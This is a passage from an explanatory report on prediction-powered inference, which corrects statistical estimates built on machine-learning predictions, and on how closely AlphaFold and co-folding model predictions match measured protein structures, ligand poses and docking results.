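Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested tuning on simulated outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, using the true value plus random noise as the prediction. Tuned PPI performed like plain PPI when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and like using the measurements alone when it was 2. When it was 1, tuned PPI clearly beat both. According to the formulas, plain PPI gains nothing at that level because the errors vary as much as the outcome, but giving the predictions half weight cuts the variance in half.

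### A ceiling on what predictions can add

The fraction N/(N + n) approaches 1 as predictions accumulate but never reaches it. The variance therefore stays above (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²), and the effective sample size stays below

n / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation of prediction and truth (ρ) | Upper limit, as a multiple of n | Upper limit with 200 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 392 |
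| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1,053 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 10,050 |

If predictions correlate with measurements at 0.9, which is considered excellent in most fields, any number of predictions, even hundreds of millions, is worth at most 853 extra measurements to someone who already has 200. Raising the correlation to 0.99 increases the maximum effective total, including the original 200, almost tenfold.

### Regression coefficients and other quantities

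The same recipe works for a slope:

PPI slope = (slope of predictions, unmeasured sample) + (slope of measured values − slope of predictions, both in the measured sample)

In the seed trial, satellite predictions gave an effect of 7.5 bags per hectare, but the true effect was 10. Suppose the researchers weigh the harvest on a few hundred randomly chosen farms. On those farms, the effect is 10.3 bags by weight and 7.7 by prediction. Adding the difference, called the rectifier, to the original estimate gives a corrected effect of 7.5 + (10.3 − 7.7) = 10.1 bags. This works even if the seed makes leaves greener without adding grain, because the rectifier includes prediction errors from any cause.

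PPI also changes which predictors are useful. In *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data*, Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2026) examine linear regression with noise of constant size. They study a closely related correction, and the gain depends on how strongly prediction and truth correlate after removing what the study's explanatory variables account for. For the ten-variable simulation, the limits are easy to calculate if each forest is an ideal predictor:

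| Variables given to the forest | Naive slope | PPI slope, on average | Upper limit on effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 | 1 | 10 × n |
| First and second | 1 | 1 | 1.1 × n |
| Second to tenth | 0 | 1 | 10 × n |
| Second and third | 0 | 1 | 1.25 × n |

With PPI, the forest without the first variable works as well as the forest with all ten. The measured sample supplies the missing effect, and the forest's predictions account for most of the other variation in the outcome. The forest with only the first two variables gave the right slope when its predictions were used without correction, but it adds almost nothing to PPI.

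A predictor that uses only the study's own explanatory variables often adds no precision. Song and colleagues saw this in data on 46,418 locations, which they used to estimate how housing prices relate to income, night-time lights and road length. When they predicted prices from those same three variables, the intervals were about as wide as those from measurements alone, and sometimes wider. The intervals shrank substantially after they added a simulated fourth variable that closely tracked the price.

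Many other statistics, including medians and the coefficients of logistic regression (a model for yes-or-no outcomes), are the values that minimize an average loss. The loss for a mean, for example, is the squared distance from each observation. PPI corrects the loss itself:

corrected loss = (loss from predictions, unmeasured sample) + (loss from measured values − loss from predictions, both in the measured sample)

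The original method tests each possible value of the estimand and keeps those compatible with the data. This becomes impractical for logistic regression with more than two or three coefficients. *PPI++* minimizes the corrected loss directly and puts an interval around the result.

The rectifier differs between estimands, so a correction calculated for one will not work for another. Once its constant shift is removed, the body-fat formula has a rectifier of zero for average body fat but −1.7 percentage points for the share of adults above 45% body fat (5.0% predicted, 6.7% true).

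### Tests where the answer was known

In the *Science* version of their paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated the share of galaxies with spiral arms. They had 1,364,122 labeled images from Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies. In each of 100 trials, they drew a small random sample, hid the labels of all the other galaxies and used a model's predictions in their place. The naive intervals missed the true share, while the PPI intervals contained it at the intended rate and were much narrower than those from labels alone.

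To show that more than 20% of galaxies are spirals, the classical method needed 449 labels and PPI needed 189, which is 58% fewer. In the paper's tests on protein modifications, yeast promoters and deforestation, PPI needed between 15% and 60% fewer labels.

Another test estimated the regression coefficient relating income to private health insurance among 378,817 Californians in 2019. The predictor was trained on the previous year's data. The naive interval missed the true coefficient, while the PPI interval contained it and was narrower than the classical one.

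Salerno and colleagues corrected the turnout estimates for the Florida voters using self-reported race for a random 20% of them. The error fell from 1.0 percentage point to 0.02 for white voters and from 1.7 points to 0.6 for the category "other", but rose from 0.1 points to 0.2 for Black voters. The estimated gap between white and Black turnout went from 2.5 points to 3.5, closer to the true gap of 3.3. PPI removes bias on average but adds sampling error from the measured sample, so it can worsen an estimate that was already close.

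In all these tests, the researchers knew every true value and hid most of them at random, so the tests show how well PPI works when its conditions hold. Because the proof that PPI works with any predictor relies on those conditions, a scientist with a real measured sample has to establish that they hold.

### A random sample from the right population

The errors in the measured sample must be typical of those in the unmeasured sample. Drawing the measured sample at random from the population under study ensures this, apart from chance. Suppose instead that volunteers choose which ponds to survey, and that a pond with frogs is twice as likely to be chosen as one without. In a region where the percentages in the pond table hold exactly, the true share of ponds with frogs is 26%, but the surveys alone would give 41%. PPI would give 31%, because the volunteers would find as many false negatives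 as false positives and the rectifier would be zero.

Song and colleagues ran a similar test with the housing data. They made expensive locations two, five or ten times as likely to enter the measured sample as the rest. Every method they tried, including the one that used only measurements, gave biased coefficients, and the bias generally grew as the selection got stronger.

When selection depends on something the researchers have recorded for every unit, they can correct for it by reweighting. Suppose the ecologists survey 4% of the ponds near roads and 1% of the remote ones. Each surveyed pond near a road then represents 25 ponds and each surveyed remote pond represents 100, and the rectifier becomes a weighted average of the errors. Every kind of pond needs some chance of being surveyed, because weighting can't correct for a kind that nobody visits. Very unequal weights widen the interval.

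Angelopoulos and colleagues extend PPI in this way to *covariate shift*, where the two samples have different mixes of inputs but the same relation between inputs and outcome. If that relation changes, for example because frogs in another region have a different call, the ecologists need surveys from that region. Song and colleagues recommend comparing the recorded inputs of the two samples. They add that the assumption of a shared relation is largely untestable, because the outcomes of the unmeasured units are unknown, and that researchers should justify it from the study design.

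Existing measurements often don't meet this condition. The Protein Data Bank, for example, overrepresents heavily studied proteins and is not a random sample of any species' proteins. The problem is milder in Salerno and colleagues' obesity study, which uses X-ray scans from 2017–2018 to correct data that include people surveyed in 2021–2023. The correction moved the estimates closer to the scan-based ones, as the researchers expected, but it assumes that the two groups represent the same population even though the pandemic began between the two periods.

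### Separate training data

A model usually makes smaller errors on the cases in its training data than on new ones. If the measured sample was part of that data, the rectifier will be too small and will seem more precise than it is. Song and colleagues call this reuse *double-dipping*. They tested it with measured samples of 1,000 locations and a predictor trained either on other locations only or on those plus the measured sample. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals for the income coefficient, using tuned PPI.

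| Other locations in the training data | Coverage with separate training data | Coverage with double-dipping |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| 4,600 | 90.0% | 83.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.0% | 51.0% |

Including the measured sample in the training data did no visible harm when it made up only 4% of that data. When it made up half, the intervals were less than a third as wide as those from measurements alone, and about half of them missed the true value. An unusually narrow interval can therefore be a warning sign.

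The simplest remedy is to use measurements newer than the model's training data, as Han and colleagues did for their homodimer cutoffs. Researchers who must train their own model on the measured sample can use *cross-fitting*. They divide the sample into, say, five parts, train the model on four and predict the fifth, and repeat until every unit has a prediction from a model trained without it. They must also make all choices about the model, such as which inputs to include, without using the part it will predict.

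### Enough measurements

The formulas for the interval assume that averages follow a bell curve and that the sample gives a good estimate of how much the errors vary. Both assumptions can fail in small samples, especially when errors are rare. Suppose a model predicts a frog that is not there in one pond in 100 and is right about the rest. A survey of 50 ponds will include no errors about 60% of the time. The estimated rectifier and its variance will then both be zero, and the PPI interval will be the same as the naive one. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that do not rely on the bell-curve approximation.

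Tuning has a cost of its own, because the researchers must estimate λ from the same few measurements. According to Song and colleagues, Mani and colleagues (2025) showed that for normally distributed data, tuned PPI beats measurements alone only if

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

The correlation has to exceed 0.35 with 10 measurements, but only 0.07 with 200. The guarantee that tuning never hurts therefore applies only to large samples. Most studies with a few hundred measurements can easily meet the threshold, but a study that splits its measured sample into many small groups may miss it in some of them.

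### Trustworthy measurements

PPI treats the measured values as the truth. If the agency's scanner reads one point too high for everyone, the PPI estimate will also be one point too high, however many people the agency scans. In the galaxy test, the measured values were volunteers' classifications, so PPI estimated the share of galaxies that volunteers would label as spiral. That could differ from the true share of spirals if volunteers misclassified some galaxies.

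Random errors in a continuous measurement, such as weight, widen the interval for an average without biasing it, but random errors in a yes-or-no measurement usually cause bias. If ecologists overlook the frog in a tenth of the ponds where it lives, they will underestimate the share of ponds it occupies by a tenth, with or without PPI. They could correct this by surveying some of the ponds again with a more reliable method, if one exists. PPI cannot correct the bias when the best available method is flawed, as with diabetes records that omit undiagnosed patients.

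### Choosing which units to measure

Measurements are most informative where the model is likely to be wrong, so researchers can sample those units with higher probability and use weights to keep the estimate unbiased. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), Ma and Candès describe an earlier method of this kind, by Zrnic and Candès. If a model gives a probability p that the answer is yes, the method defines its uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, and samples units in proportion to that uncertainty. A pond with a p of 0.5 has an uncertainty of 1, and one with a p of 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.1. The first pond is therefore ten times as likely to be surveyed, and if both are surveyed, the model's error on the second gets ten times the weight.

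These large weights make the method fragile when the model is confidently wrong. If a pond had little chance of being surveyed, an error in its prediction will usually be missed, but will shift the estimate a lot if the pond is surveyed. OPAL therefore learns from data how steeply the chance of measurement should rise with uncertainty, and also takes the estimand into account.

Ma and Candès tested OPAL on chest X-rays, estimating the odds ratio for an enlarged heart between patients above and below 40. Each patient's error affects this ratio more when the group is smaller and the condition is rarer in it, so selecting images by uncertainty alone gives such a group too few expert readings. With experts reading 10% to 20% of the images, OPAL reached an effective sample size of nearly three times the number of readings, and it outperformed both uncertainty-based selection and tuned PPI with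 readings chosen uniformly at random. The ceiling of n/(1 − ρ²) applies only to uniform random sampling, so careful selection can exceed it.

### When the explanatory variable is a prediction

When a study predicts an explanatory variable, such as exposure to fine dust, the corrected loss can lack a clear lowest point. Song and colleagues describe a method by Kluger and colleagues, *predict-then-debias*, that avoids this problem. It corrects the estimated coefficient instead of the loss, just as PPI corrects a slope. A study of dust and asthma would estimate the slope twice in the measured sample, once with metered exposure and once with predicted exposure, and use the difference to correct the slope in the full data.

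This makes public databases of predictions easier to use, because the model behind them no longer has to include the variables the study adjusts for. Poor predictions still won't narrow the interval much. In the housing data, Song and colleagues used satellite predictions for the price and all three explanatory variables and found only modest gains over measurements alone.

### How new is the idea?

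Survey statisticians have long known the method for averages. Salerno and colleagues quote Bose, who in 1943 wrote about estimating a quantity "sometimes difficult or uneconomic to measure directly" from a related one that is easier to obtain. In *double sampling*, or two-phase sampling, an investigator records the variable that is easier to obtain for a large sample and the one that is harder to measure for a small part of it. Every PPI study uses this design, with a machine-learning prediction as the easier variable.

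The formulas match too. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that their estimate of a mean is the difference estimator from survey sampling. Song and colleagues state that the tuned version corresponds to the generalized regression estimator, also from survey sampling. *PPI++* adds that a standard estimator for missing data is tuned PPI with λ fixed at 1/(1 + n/N), which is 0.98 for the ponds.

Gronsbell and colleagues trace the approach for regression to work by Chen and Chen in 2000 and to a framework introduced by the economist Arnold Zellner in 1962. Chen and Chen's estimator adjusts the coefficient itself and, in large samples, is never less precise than an estimate from the measurements alone. When the regression models for both the outcome and the prediction are correct, it is also at least as precise as the best tuned version of PPI.

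PPI's inventors say it is new mainly because it is more general. Much earlier work either fitted the predictive model to the study's own data or made assumptions about the model's quality. PPI treats a model from elsewhere as a black box and assumes nothing about how good it is. It also covers any estimand that minimizes a convex loss (one with a single valley), and its intervals need not rely on large-sample approximations. Song and colleagues similarly note that survey research concentrated on means and totals and on a few interpretable variables. Scientists could therefore already find the method for averages in a survey-sampling textbook, and the recent work is more useful for estimates such as a logistic regression coefficient corrected for an AI system's errors.

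Researchers have developed many versions of the method since 2023. Some replace the single weight λ with a matrix of weights, and one called RePPI learns from the measured sample how best to use the predictions. Song and colleagues advise reporting the analysis of measurements alone next to any PPI result, so that readers can see whether the predictions changed the estimate and how much precision they added. They also warn that a narrower interval does not validate the predictor.

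Salerno and colleagues list survival times, spatial data and time series among the areas where methods are still being developed. They also point to studies with no measured sample, where PPI cannot calculate a rectifier. Some researchers have tried to correct satellite estimates of wealth without new measurements, but this requires making assumptions about the errors, and PPI was designed to avoid such assumptions.

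## How closely do predicted protein structures match measured ones?

The corrections in the last section need measured samples, which structural biologists keep producing. Whenever the Protein Data Bank (PDB) releases a structure that a model's developers could not have trained on, anyone can compare it with the model's prediction. These comparisons show that AlphaFold usually gets the overall fold right but often gets details wrong, including some in the regions with the highest confidence scores.

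### How experiments produce a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues. Each residue contributes a short stretch of backbone and a side chain that sticks out from it. A structure file lists each atom's position in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a meter. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

In X-ray crystallography, the electrons in a protein crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of spots. Detectors record the brightness of the spots but not how the scattered waves line up with each other (their phases), and locating the electrons requires both. Most researchers estimate the missing phases from a similar structure, a method called *molecular replacement*. They can then calculate an *electron density map*, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are, and fit the protein's atoms into it.

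In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice and image many thousands of copies lying at different angles. Software combines the images into a three-dimensional map, and the researchers again fit atoms into it. In both methods, the map is blurred wherever the protein moves or takes several shapes, so the positions of atoms there are partly guesswork.

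### How AlphaFold produces one

AlphaFold starts from the protein's sequence and a *multiple sequence alignment*, which lines up related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch, because a change in one often has to be offset by a change in the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from known structures and predicts the position of each atom. It does not simulate the folding process.

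Known structures can affect a prediction in two ways, as Karelina, Noh and Dror explain in *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?* (2023). The network is trained on them, up to April 2018 for AlphaFold 2, and it can also use them as templates for a particular prediction. A fair test must therefore use proteins whose structures were available neither for training nor as templates.

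### Two confidence scores

AlphaFold's pLDDT score is a prediction of another score, the *local distance difference test* (lDDT), which requires a measured structure. Each residue's lDDT is calculated from the distances to its neighbors within 15 Å. The score is the average of the shares of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If the prediction reproduces 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% of the distances at the four tolerances, the residue scores about 78 out of 100.

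Users generally treat a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence and one below 70 as low. The score concerns only a residue's surroundings, so it does not measure whether distant parts of the protein are correctly placed relative to each other. A region with a low score may have a stable shape that AlphaFold failed to find, or no stable shape at all.

*Predicted aligned error* (PAE) indicates how confident a prediction is about the arrangement of distant parts of a protein. For each pair of residues, it estimates how many ångströms the second would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were lined up on the first. In a protein with two compact domains joined by a flexible linker, every residue in both domains may have a pLDDT above 90 while the PAE between the domains is 25 Å. A biologist could then rely on the predicted shape of each domain but not on the predicted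 angle between them.

Both scores describe agreement with the kind of structure found in the PDB. They do not estimate how strongly a protein binds a drug, how stable it is, or how much time it spends in each of its shapes.

### A comparison with crystallographic maps

A PDB structure is itself an interpretation of a map, so some researchers have argued that where an AlphaFold prediction differs from it, the prediction may be right and the PDB structure wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* by comparing the predictions directly with the maps.

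"AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination" compares predictions with electron density maps for crystal structures that the PDB received between December 2021 and May 2022. The maps were recalculated from the raw X-ray data without using the deposited structures, and the 102 best were kept. AlphaFold predictions were used to obtain the maps, so any remaining bias would favor AlphaFold. The deposited structures still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, against 0.56 for the predictions.

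Measured structures of the same protein also differ from one another, so Terwilliger and colleagues used 926 pairs of high-resolution structures as a baseline. In each pair, the same protein had formed different types of crystal. The table compares the differences within these pairs with the differences between predicted and measured structures. Backbone positions are those of the alpha carbon, the backbone atom that carries the side chain.

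| | Prediction and deposited structure | Two crystal structures of one protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone deviation | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| The same after removing smooth distortion | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains in a different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains clearly incompatible with the map | 7% | 2% |

The second row shows that much of the backbone error is a gentle bending of the whole molecule or a shift of one domain against another. After the researchers computationally corrected these distortions, the predicted backbones matched the measured ones as closely as the backbones from two crystals match each other. The side-chain errors are separate from the backbone errors, because the researchers measured them after attaching each predicted side chain to the correct backbone. Probably between 7% and 20% of the predicted side chains are wrong, since some of those that differ may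 be in alternative positions that the map cannot rule out.

The baseline may make AlphaFold look slightly less accurate than it is, because the baseline pairs were all high-resolution structures, while the test proteins' structures were relatively difficult to determine.

Terwilliger and colleagues also sorted the backbone errors by confidence score:

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å off |
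|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal structures | 0.3 Å | 5% |

pLDDT clearly separates well-predicted regions from poorly predicted ones, but a tenth of the residues in the top category were still more than 2 Å from their measured position. This does not mean that pLDDT is miscalibrated, because it is a local score, not an error range for absolute positions. A residue can correctly receive a high score because its surroundings are predicted perfectly, even if its whole domain is in the wrong place. In DeepMind's own tests, pLDDT was right on average and had a correlation of 0.76 with the true lDDT.

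Most of the errors are also small, but a few are enormous, and there are far more of these large errors than a bell curve would produce. One protein in the set forms a pair by swapping domains with its partner, but AlphaFold predicted a compact single chain. Someone who estimates a correction from a few dozen measured structures could easily miss such cases, as with the rare false frogs in the pond survey.

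The test set favored AlphaFold in one respect: 86% of its residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with only 36% in AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins. Proteins that form good crystals tend to be rigid, which makes them easier to predict. In DeepMind's larger comparison with recent PDB structures, the median backbone deviation was 2.3 Å, more than twice the figure for this test set.

### What newer models have changed

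These results describe AlphaFold 2, the version behind most of the public database. It predicts proteins without the small molecules, ions or chemical modifications that affect many structures. *Co-folding* models, such as AlphaFold 3 (released in 2024), Boltz-2, Chai-1 and Protenix, predict a protein together with its partners, including *ligands* (molecules that bind to it, such as drugs).

In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) ran four of these models on FoldBench, a set of measured complexes. They scored predicted interfaces between proteins from 0 to 1 using DockQ. Researchers call a score of at least 0.23 acceptable and one of at least 0.80 high quality. A ligand prediction succeeded if the ligand was within 2 Å of its measured position and its contacts with the protein were largely right. The figures are for each model's most confident prediction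 out of 25.

| Share of successful predictions | AlphaFold 3 | Protenix | ESMFold2 | OpenDDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and ligand | 61% | 63% | 64% | 55% |
| Two proteins, acceptable | 74% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| Two proteins, high quality | 45% | 44% | 45% | 42% |
| Antibody and target, acceptable | 52% | 48% | 52% | 59% |
| Antibody and target, high quality | 25% | 23% | 24% | 29% |

Antibody structures are hard to predict partly because antibodies evolve in one person's immune system within weeks. The sequence alignment therefore lacks the long history of paired changes that would help identify which residues touch.

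CASP, a blind contest in which researchers predict structures before the measured ones are released, established AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2020. It has been less informative about co-folding. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 round, CASP16, obtained unreleased ligand complexes from drug companies, but that there were few targets, the PDB already held very similar structures, and most of the new deep-learning methods did not take part. Jang and colleagues later ran predictions for 18 multi-protein complexes from that round. AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.84 on TM-score, a measure of overall shape on which 1 is perfect, but only 0.51 on DockQ, which measures the accuracy of the interfaces between chains. Its predictions typically had the right overall arrangement but flaws at those interfaces.

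### Proteins with more than one shape

Many proteins work by changing shape, but a standard prediction gives one structure or several similar ones. Viral fusion proteins, found on the surface of viruses such as influenza and Ebola, are an extreme case. They start in an unstable "prefusion" shape, then refold into a very different "postfusion" shape to merge the virus with a cell. Vaccine designers need to know both shapes, because antibodies against the postfusion shape often give no protection.

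In *Prediction of pre- and postfusion conformations of class I fusion proteins*, Gülesen, Most and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold2-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold2 for protein complexes, on fusion proteins from five viruses. With default settings, it produced no postfusion structures, even though its training data included many of those structures. The Protein Data Bank holds more prefusion than postfusion structures for many of these proteins, and the predictions also favored prefusion structures.

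The researchers then supplied postfusion structures from other viruses as templates and removed the part of the protein that usually detaches during fusion. With these changes, the model produced postfusion structures for all four viruses to which this applies. But most of the correct predictions, apart from those for Ebola and some for influenza, had a pLDDT below 70, so anyone following the usual practice of discarding low-confidence predictions would have discarded them. The method also requires knowing beforehand that a second shape exists and roughly what it looks like.

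Co-folding models could in principle do better, because a ligand in the input might indicate which shape the protein should take. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested this on Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 reproduced the change in shape in 4 of the 19 crystal structures where the ligand had twisted a piece of the backbone, and in none of another 20 where a loop had swung open by about 8 Å.

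A model that predicts all of a protein's shapes correctly may still get their proportions wrong. A protein might spend 90% of its time in one shape and 10% in another, and its activity could depend on that ratio. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) reports that a co-folding model with high structural accuracy gave the wrong ratios in nearly every case. A researcher who treats 100 predictions as a sample of the protein's behavior would be making the naive substitution described earlier.

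### Ligands the model has not seen before

Škrinjar and colleagues asked how much of the success with ligands comes from memorizing training data. They collected 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that the PDB released after September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. For each one they found the most similar complex in the training data, counting two as similar only if similar ligands sat in the same way in similar pockets. The success of all four models fell steadily as similarity decreased. The models failed when the ligand had to sit in the pocket in a new way. They seldom failed to find the pocket itself, which AlphaFold 3 modeled well in 92% of cases.

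On the least familiar complexes from this collection, Jang and colleagues measured success rates of 29% for AlphaFold 3, 28% for ESMFold2 and 21% for Protenix, less than half their rates on FoldBench. Combining the internal representations of four models greatly improved antibody predictions but did no better on these complexes than AlphaFold 3 alone. Boltz-2's training data included over 25,000 additional PDB entries, which made more of the test cases familiar but didn't improve results on the unfamiliar ones. In *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, Walters sees the same decline in two other recent models, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3.

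Lower success on unfamiliar complexes does not prove memorization, because those complexes might simply be harder. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that Boltz-2 placed ligands correctly in 66% of complexes from familiar protein families and 46% of those from new ones. But smina, a conventional docking program that scores positions with an energy formula, also did worse on the new families, dropping from 86% to 62%. Difficulty could therefore account for all of Boltz-2's gap. It less easily explains a second experiment, in which Boltz-2 ran without the sequence alignment. Its success stayed at 66% on familiar families but fell from 46% to 2% on new ones. Boltz-2 apparently needed the alignment's evolutionary information only for proteins it had not memorized.

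In the Mac1 study, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of 489 ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program. Success had no meaningful relation to how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data, which seems to contradict the memorization account. But the PDB already held many structures of Mac1 with other ligands in the same pocket. Molecules with different chemical formulas can fill the same space, which is why Škrinjar and colleagues compared positions as well as formulas. The Mac1 result is therefore relevant to a drug company that already has dozens of structures of its target, while a company with a new target should expect a success rate closer to the 20–30% range.

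### Mutations

A mutation usually changes one letter of the input and barely alters the alignment of related sequences, so the prediction may hardly change even if the real protein no longer folds. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), whose work the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics* describes, mutated binding sites until bulky side chains filled the space where the ligand belongs. Co-folding models still placed the ligand there with high confidence, although it could not physically fit. A confident prediction for a mutant is therefore weak evidence that the mutant still binds the ligand. These mutations were deliberately extreme, so the result does not show how often the models misjudge the single changes that cause most inherited diseases.

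### Can predicted structures help find drugs?

Drug designers often use *docking*, in which a program tries many positions for a molecule in a protein's pocket and scores how well each one fits. They can dock into a measured structure or a predicted one. Studies differ on whether the choice matters, largely because they measure different things.

Karelina and colleagues studied 18 G-protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), the family targeted by about a third of approved drugs. None had a known structure when AlphaFold 2's training data ended. The researchers docked ligands whose true positions were known from experiments, and counted a docked position as correct if it was within 2 Å of the true one. They never docked a ligand into a structure measured with that same ligand, since that would give away the answer.

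Docking placed 44% of ligands correctly with measured protein structures, 15% with AlphaFold models and 9% with older models built from related proteins. The last two figures do not differ significantly, even though AlphaFold's pockets were far more accurate, with a median deviation of 1.3 Å against 3.3 Å for the older models. AlphaFold's pockets were nearly as close to the measured pockets as the measured pockets were to each other. Yet measured pockets still gave better docking results than AlphaFold pockets with the same deviation. A few misplaced side-chain atoms can block a ligand while barely affecting the average deviation. *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery*, a review, cites similar figures from a broader collection of proteins, about 20% for AlphaFold 2 and 40% for crystal structures.

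Lyu, Kapolka and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*, objected that such tests use known ligands, which favor measured structures. A pocket adapts to the ligand bound in it during the experiment, and chemists then look for new ligands that suit the published pocket. The team docked the same libraries of 490 million and 1.6 billion molecules into predicted and measured structures of two receptors, then made hundreds of the top-ranked molecules and tested them in the laboratory.

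| | Karelina and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does docking put a known ligand where it really sits? | Do new molecules chosen by docking really bind? |
| Proteins | 18 GPCRs | Sigma-2 receptor and serotonin 2A receptor |
| Success with predicted structures | 15% | 54% and 26% |
| Success with measured structures | 44% | 51% and 23% |

For the sigma-2 receptor, 64 of the 119 molecules selected using the predicted structure were active, compared with 70 of the 138 selected using the measured one. The rate was 3 percentage points higher for the predicted structure, with a 95% interval of about 12 points either side, so the study rules out a large disadvantage for AlphaFold but not a modest one.

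In the same study, Lyu and colleagues also reproduced the backward-looking result. When they docked the 138 molecules from the measured-structure search into the predicted structure, none still ranked among the top 300,000. The two structures led to different molecules, and only one of the 134 active ones shared its chemical core with an active molecule from the other search. AlphaFold's pocket may be another shape that the real receptor can take. A cryo-EM structure of the serotonin receptor with one of the new molecules supports this, because it shows several side chains where AlphaFold had put them.

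The serotonin 2A receptor appears in both studies. Karelina and colleagues found that docking LSD into the receptor's AlphaFold model gave a worse position for the drug than docking it into an older, less accurate model. The predicted structure was therefore good for suggesting new drugs but poor at showing how a known one binds. In a search for new molecules, laboratory tests show which predictions failed, as they do for predicted homodimers, but a chemist who wants to improve a drug by adding an atom in the right place needs to know the drug's exact position.

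The favorable result is subject to a selection effect, because Lyu and colleagues chose receptors for which AlphaFold had predicted an open pocket. They mention several others whose predicted pockets were too collapsed to hold a ligand. A third receptor, TAAR1, is a target for antipsychotic drugs. *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1* reports that 60% of the molecules tested after docking into AlphaFold models of TAAR1 were active. *Structure based discovery of antipsychotic-like TAAR1 agonists* reports a substantially lower hit rate from a later search with the measured structure. But the team that used AlphaFold had started with 100 models and kept those that best picked out known TAAR1 ligands, so they had used measurements to help choose the prediction.

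Sometimes the docking program, rather than the protein structure, limits accuracy. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, Wong, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) used docking to match antibacterial compounds to their target proteins. The AUC was 0.48 with AlphaFold structures and 0.46 with measured ones. Random guessing scores 0.5, so a better structure would not have helped.

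### Turning interface scores into probabilities

Researchers often choose which predicted complexes to trust by their *ipTM*, a score between 0 and 1 for how well AlphaFold has positioned the chains relative to each other. It is calculated from the predicted aligned error (PAE). For one residue, take every residue j in the other chains and average

1 / (1 + (PAE to residue j / d₀)²)

where d₀ is a distance that grows with the length of the chains. A PAE of zero contributes 1, and a PAE equal to d₀ contributes 0.5. The ipTM is the highest of these averages over all residues.

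This formula does not make ipTM a probability of being right, but many users read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance. In October 2026, Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson measured and corrected the error in this reading in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*. Using complexes with known structures, they fitted a step function that gives, for each ipTM, the share of predictions that reach a chosen DockQ threshold. They used *isotonic regression*, which keeps the function from ever decreasing, so calibration never reverses the order of two predictions. If 55% of the predictions with an ipTM near 0.8 reach the threshold, the calibrated score is 0.55.

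The table shows the average gap between the stated probability and the observed success rate, in percentage points.

| Complexes and DockQ standard | ipTM read as a probability | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody and target, acceptable | 15 | 3 |
| Antibody and target, high quality | 33 | 1 |
| General complexes, acceptable | 8 | 2 |
| General complexes, high quality | 44 | 1 |

The raw score can't be an accurate probability for both standards, because an interface is much less likely to be excellent than acceptable.

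A calibration fitted to one population of complexes can fail on another (domain shift). Sagadinov and colleagues applied the staircase for general complexes to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database that have measured structures. The calibrated score was worse than the raw one for acceptable interfaces, where the gap rose from 10 points to 12, and for medium-quality ones, where it rose from 9 to 16. Only the gap for high-quality interfaces shrank, from 31 points to 8. A new staircase fitted to about 30 of the 304 complexes gave smaller gaps than the raw score at every standard. As with prediction-powered inference (PPI), a small measured sample from the target population was more useful than a large one from a different population.

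All the complexes in these tests exist, so the calibrated score estimates how good a predicted interface is if the two proteins bind. A biologist who doesn't know whether they bind needs a separate estimate of that. Calibration also can't correct a wrong ranking. *Stable simulations do not guarantee functional engagement* describes five AlphaFold 3 predictions of the drug seladelpar bound to a human receptor. Four put the drug about 8 Å from its true position, while the fifth was 3.5 Å off but had the lowest confidence.

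### Are predictions good enough?

The best argument that predictions suffice for many purposes comes from crystallography. *AlphaFold two years on*, a 2024 review, reports that molecular replacement with AlphaFold models solved 208 of 215 crystal structures. The researchers who first solved the structures had used a more laborious method, probably because no known structure was similar enough. Terwilliger and colleagues drew their accuracy test from the same 215 structures, so predictions with many misplaced side chains were still close enough to supply the missing phases, and the X-ray data then corrected the remaining errors.

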